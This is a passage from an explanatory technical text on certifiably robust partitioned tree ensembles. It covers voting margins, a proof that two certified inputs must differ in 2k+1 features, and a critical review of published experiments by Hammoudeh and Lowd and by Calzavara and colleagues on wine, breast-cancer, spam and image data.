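| Weather | 92.6 | 85.3 (2) | 71.4 (3) | 55.3 (1) |
| Ames | 88.1 | 84.6 (1) | 61.8 (2) | 47.1 (none) |

A unanimous vote certifies two altered features with 5 blocks, 12 with 25 blocks and about 25 with 50. But members become less accurate as their blocks shrink, and every wrong vote reduces the margin. The median radius therefore rises and then falls as the number of blocks grows. On CIFAR-10 it peaks at 11 pixels with 115 blocks. With 250 blocks, a unanimous vote would certify about 125 pixels, but each member uses only about four pixels, and the median radius is 4.

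The loss of accuracy that comes with a large radius differs greatly between datasets. On MNIST, using 25 blocks gives a median radius of 9 pixels and lowers accuracy by 3.8 points compared with the undefended model. At the largest median radius for each of the other datasets, accuracy falls by 16.5 points on Weather (four features), 22.5 points on Ames (three features) and 33 points on CIFAR-10 (11 pixels). The loss on MNIST is probably so small because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, so 31 scattered pixels are often enough to recognise a digit.

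Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the accuracy of an undefended model as an upper bound for their ensembles, given the same model type and training settings. A different type of model may exceed this bound. On Ames, a linear model trained on all the features scored 89.3%, slightly more than the boosted trees in the table.

A model that gives every input the same answer is at the other extreme. Altering features cannot change its prediction, so its certified accuracy is the same at every radius. On Ames, always predicting the median price in the training data is close enough for 31.4% of the houses. The best partition that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested also certified 31.4% at ten altered features, so at that radius it had no advantage over a constant answer.

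### Interactions between features

Two features interact if the meaning of one depends on the value of the other. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that if such features go to different members, no member can use the combination. For example, their Weather data include the date and the latitude. July is warm in the north and cold in the south, and January is the reverse. If these four cases are equally common, a tree with both features could always be right, but a tree with only the month or only the latitude is right half of the time, and adding up the votes of such trees doesn't recover the lost combination.

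It is hard to measure how much of the loss in accuracy comes from losing interactions and how much from having fewer features. Linear models offer a rough comparison because they add up a separate contribution from each feature and so can't use interactions. On Weather, the boosted trees lost 7.4 points when going from one block to five and the linear models lost only 2.7, as one would expect if the trees had lost useful interactions. But on Ames the linear models lost more, 7.2 points compared with 3.4 for the boosted trees, so these figures don't settle the question.

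### A limit on every method

Some of the accuracy loss would occur with any defence. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, and both predictions are certified for k altered features, the inputs must differ in at least 2k+1 features.

To prove this, suppose two certified inputs with different labels differ in at most 2k features. We can split those features into two groups of at most k and build a mixture that takes the second input's values in one group and the first input's values everywhere else. The mixture differs from the first input in at most k features, so it must receive the first input's label. It differs from the second input only in the other group, which also has at most k features, so it must receive the second input's label as well. A classifier gives each input only one label, so at least one of the certificates must be false.

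The two messages from the first spam filter differ in all four features, so they can't both have a certificate for k = 2.

| | Links | Account age (days) | Capitals (%) | Length (words) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize message | 7 | 2 | 40 | 60 | spam |
| Invoice | 6 | 31 | 20 | 101 | legitimate |
| Mixture | 7 | 2 | 20 | 101 | legitimate |

The mixture is two changes away from each message. The three-tree filter classifies it as legitimate, so a spammer can get the prize message through by changing its capitals and length. A different filter might classify the mixture as spam, but then two changes would get the invoice classified as spam. For k = 1, the two messages need to differ in at least three features, so a better filter could certify both.

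The same proof works for unequal radii. If one input is certified for k₁ features and the other for k₂, they must differ in at least k₁ + k₂ + 1. Certifying inputs of one class for more features can therefore limit how many the other class can be certified for. The six-tree filter, in which every tree used two of the four features, still classifies the prize message as spam after any three features change. A message that this filter calls legitimate can't be certified for even one feature, because the two messages would have to differ in five features and there are only four. For instance, a message with no links, 10% capitals and 200 words from a 60-day-old account gets five votes out of six for "legitimate". Raising the number of links to 7 flips two of those votes, and the resulting tie counts as spam.

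The limit also caps accuracy under attack. If two test inputs belong to different classes and differ in at most 2k features, an attacker can make any classifier wrong on at least one of them. If 100 test inputs contain ten such pairs with no input in common, accuracy under attack can't exceed 90%, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes when not under attack.

How much this matters depends on the data. In the breast-cancer data, two patients rarely share an exact value in any of the 30 measurements, so the limit alone would allow k = 14. The limit is stricter for word counts, which are mostly zero, and for images with large blank areas. When Calzavara and colleagues tested three pairs of handwritten digits, the forests separating 5s from 6s tolerated the fewest altered pixels, even though that pair had the largest number of important pixels by their count. Having many informative features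 therefore doesn't guarantee a large radius.

The proof assumes that the attacker can alter any feature. If senders can't falsify their account age, and two messages have different account ages, an attacker can't reach the same mixture from both, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

No general argument can show that more than 2k+1 differing features are needed, because with that many, a classifier that gives each input the label of whichever original it matches in more features certifies both originals for k. A partitioned ensemble also needs the differing features to lie in at least 2k+1 different blocks. A tree whose block contains none of them receives the same data for both inputs and votes the same way on both. To certify both inputs, the vote has to go from a lead of at least 2k+1 for one class to an equally large lead for the other. That is a swing of at least 4k+2 votes, and each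 tree can contribute at most two, so at least 2k+1 trees must change their votes.

With three blocks and k = 1, every block must therefore contain a differing feature. If exactly three of 30 features differ, a random split into three blocks of ten puts one in each block about 25% of the time. The failures in the other 75% of cases come from partitioning, and a different method could in principle avoid them.

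The limit also makes the loss of interactions less serious. In the temperature example, a July day in the north and one in the south differ only in latitude, so no method could certify both against a change to even one feature. A model that relies on such a combination is more accurate, but an attacker can remove that gain.

### The forest under exhaustive attacks

Calzavara and colleagues compared the partitioned forest with an ordinary random forest and with random subspaces on three small datasets. They split each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and allowed every method 300 trees. For each number of altered features k, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy under attack on the validation data. These settings included the number of leaves per tree (4, 8 or 16), the design budget b and the share of features per tree in the random subspace method.

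They then searched exhaustively for attacks on the test data, so the scores are exact and don't depend on how good a proof method is. Each cell below gives accuracy without attack, then accuracy under attack. The partitioned forest uses flat voting. The last column gives the larger class's share of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | k | Partitioned forest | Random subspaces | Random forest | Larger class |
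|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1 | 0.972 / 0.861 | 0.944 / 0.833 | 0.944 / 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Wine | 2 | 0.889 / 0.750 | 0.972 / 0.722 | 1.000 / 0.389 | 0.730 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.889 / 0.611 | 0.944 / 0.444 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.730 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 0.939 / 0.912 | 0.956 / 0.912 | 0.930 / 0.877 | 0.627 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.930 / 0.851 | 0.956 / 0.833 | 0.947 / 0.842 | 0.627 |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 0.930 / 0.816 | 0.956 / 0.658 | 0.930 / 0.614 | 0.627 |
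| Spam | 1 | 0.918 / 0.837 | 0.909 / 0.837 | 0.923 / 0.766 | 0.606 |
| Spam | 2 | 0.866 / 0.782 | 0.909 / 0.736 | 0.902 / 0.449 | 0.606 |

Random subspaces do about as well as the partitioned forest when an attacker alters one feature, but the partitioned forest does better against attackers who can alter more. On the breast-cancer data at k = 3, it keeps 18 more of the 114 test patients correctly classified than random subspaces do, and 23 more than the random forest does. On the spam data at k = 2, it keeps about 42 more of the 920 messages correctly classified than random subspaces do.

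Without an attack, the partitioned forest built to withstand three altered features (k = 3) matches the random forest's accuracy on the breast-cancer data and classifies three fewer patients correctly than random subspaces. On the spam data at k = 2, it is about four percentage points less accurate than both. A spam-filter operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer one of the other two methods.

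The design budgets b chosen on the validation data all exceeded k, because a larger b lets the majority vote tolerate more wrong trees. They were 2 and 4 on the spam data for k = 1 and 2, and 2, 5 and 5 on the wine data for k = 1, 2 and 3. A separate experiment with about 100 trees on the breast-cancer data shows this effect and its limits.

| Design budget b | No attack | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
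|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.465 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.868 | 0.816 |

A large b clearly helps against three altered features but slightly hurts against one, where the total drop is only three patients. Accuracy without an attack stays the same from b = 1 to b = 5, probably because many of the measurements contain overlapping information.

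In the comparison with other methods, Calzavara and colleagues considered no b above 5. They chose 5 in three of the eight cases, so a larger value might have done better. On the wine data, b could not go much higher, because the 13 features were already split into 11 blocks. Nine trees in each round therefore have a single feature and can't use interactions between features.

### How much the scores can show

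The wine test set contains about 36 wines, so the partition's lead of 0.028 over random subspaces at k = 1 and k = 2 is one wine. The lead at k = 3 is only six wines, which could easily be chance. The 18-patient difference on the breast-cancer data is harder to attribute to chance. Calzavara and colleagues report one score per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary with a different split of the data.

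On the wine data at k = 3, the partitioned forest scored 0.611, while Robust Trees, a training method designed for small changes to every feature, scored 0.738 by assigning every wine to the larger class. Calzavara and colleagues explain that the Robust Trees training algorithm settled on a constant answer as the most robust choice. However, the scores contradict their claim that the partitioned forest was at least as robust as the other models on this data at every budget.

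A defence should at least beat a constant classifier, which always predicts the larger class. On the wine data at k = 2, the partitioned forest barely does. On the breast-cancer data at k = 3, the partitioned forest is well above this baseline, random subspaces are just above it, and the random forest is just below it. The acceptance test in the training algorithm doesn't guard against accuracy falling to this baseline under attack, because it compares each round with the larger class only on unattacked training data.

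An accuracy of 0.738 isn't possible on a single test of 36 wines, since 26 correct answers give 0.722 and 27 give 0.750. The scores of Robust Trees on the breast-cancer data don't fit 114 patients either. Calzavara and colleagues may have tested this method on a different split or averaged several runs. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because a constant answer would score about the same on any representative sample of the wines.

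Marcuzzi proposed the forest in his master's thesis, *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples* (2019). The thesis reports an earlier version of the experiments, with larger leads than in the journal article he later wrote with Calzavara and others. Comparing the two helps to judge how stable the results are. The table gives the leads in percentage points.

| Dataset and k | Over random forest, thesis | Over random forest, journal | Over random subspaces, thesis | Over random subspaces, journal |
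|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 2 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Spam, 1 | 25.4 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Spam, 2 | 59.1 | 33.3 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Wine, 2 | 60.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

The partitioned forest was never behind in either version, which supports the ranking. But every lead is smaller in the journal version, and some shrank by more than most of the gaps between the methods. The size of the advantage is therefore much less certain than the ranking.

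The experiments also don't show that disjoint blocks caused the advantage, because the partitioned forest gave each tree fewer features as well. At k = 3 on the breast-cancer data, an attacker can reach at most 27% of the partitioned forest's trees, compared with an average of 50% for random subspaces. If the random subspaces had also used three features per tree, the average would have been 28%, so almost all of the difference in reach comes from giving each tree fewer features.

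Random subspaces nevertheless did better on the validation data with 20% of the features per tree than with 10%, though the breast-cancer validation set was as small as the test set. Testing both methods with three features per tree on many different splits would show how much disjointness adds.

### Choosing the blocks

How the developer forms the blocks can matter as much as how many there are. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd use a regular pattern that gives each of T members every T-th pixel. With the same number of members and the same proof, this pattern raised certified accuracy over random blocks by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST.

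They give two reasons for preferring such a pattern. The most informative pixels are often near the centre of an image, so each member should get a share of them. Adjacent pixels also contain much the same information, so a member learns more from pixels that are far apart. A random block may contain a cluster of adjacent pixels or little besides background.

The regular pattern can fail too. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row, and a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. If the number of members is a multiple of 32, each member's pixels lie in a single column. This probably explains why 160 members certified only 42.3% of the images against 13 altered pixels, fewer than 115 members (47.7%) or 250 (44.0%). Hammoudeh and Lowd left the worst such choices out of their tables of median radii, so accuracy varies less smoothly with the number of blocks than those tables suggest. On MNIST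 with 80 members, random blocks beat the regular pattern at one altered pixel, by 72.2% to 68.0%. A developer therefore has to check a pattern on validation data before relying on it.

On the tabular datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that no fixed pattern consistently helped. The columns of a table have no natural order, so taking every T-th column is no better than drawing columns at random.

Knowing what the columns mean might still help. Suppose three independent sources each report the month and the latitude, for six columns in total. The warm and cold cases now differ in at least three features, so the 2k+1 limit allows a certificate for k = 1. If each of three trees receives one month and one latitude, all three can classify correctly, and one falsified column can change only one tree's vote. A random split into pairs does this in 6 of 15 cases. In the other nine, one tree receives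 two months, another receives two latitudes, and only the third can distinguish warm from cold.
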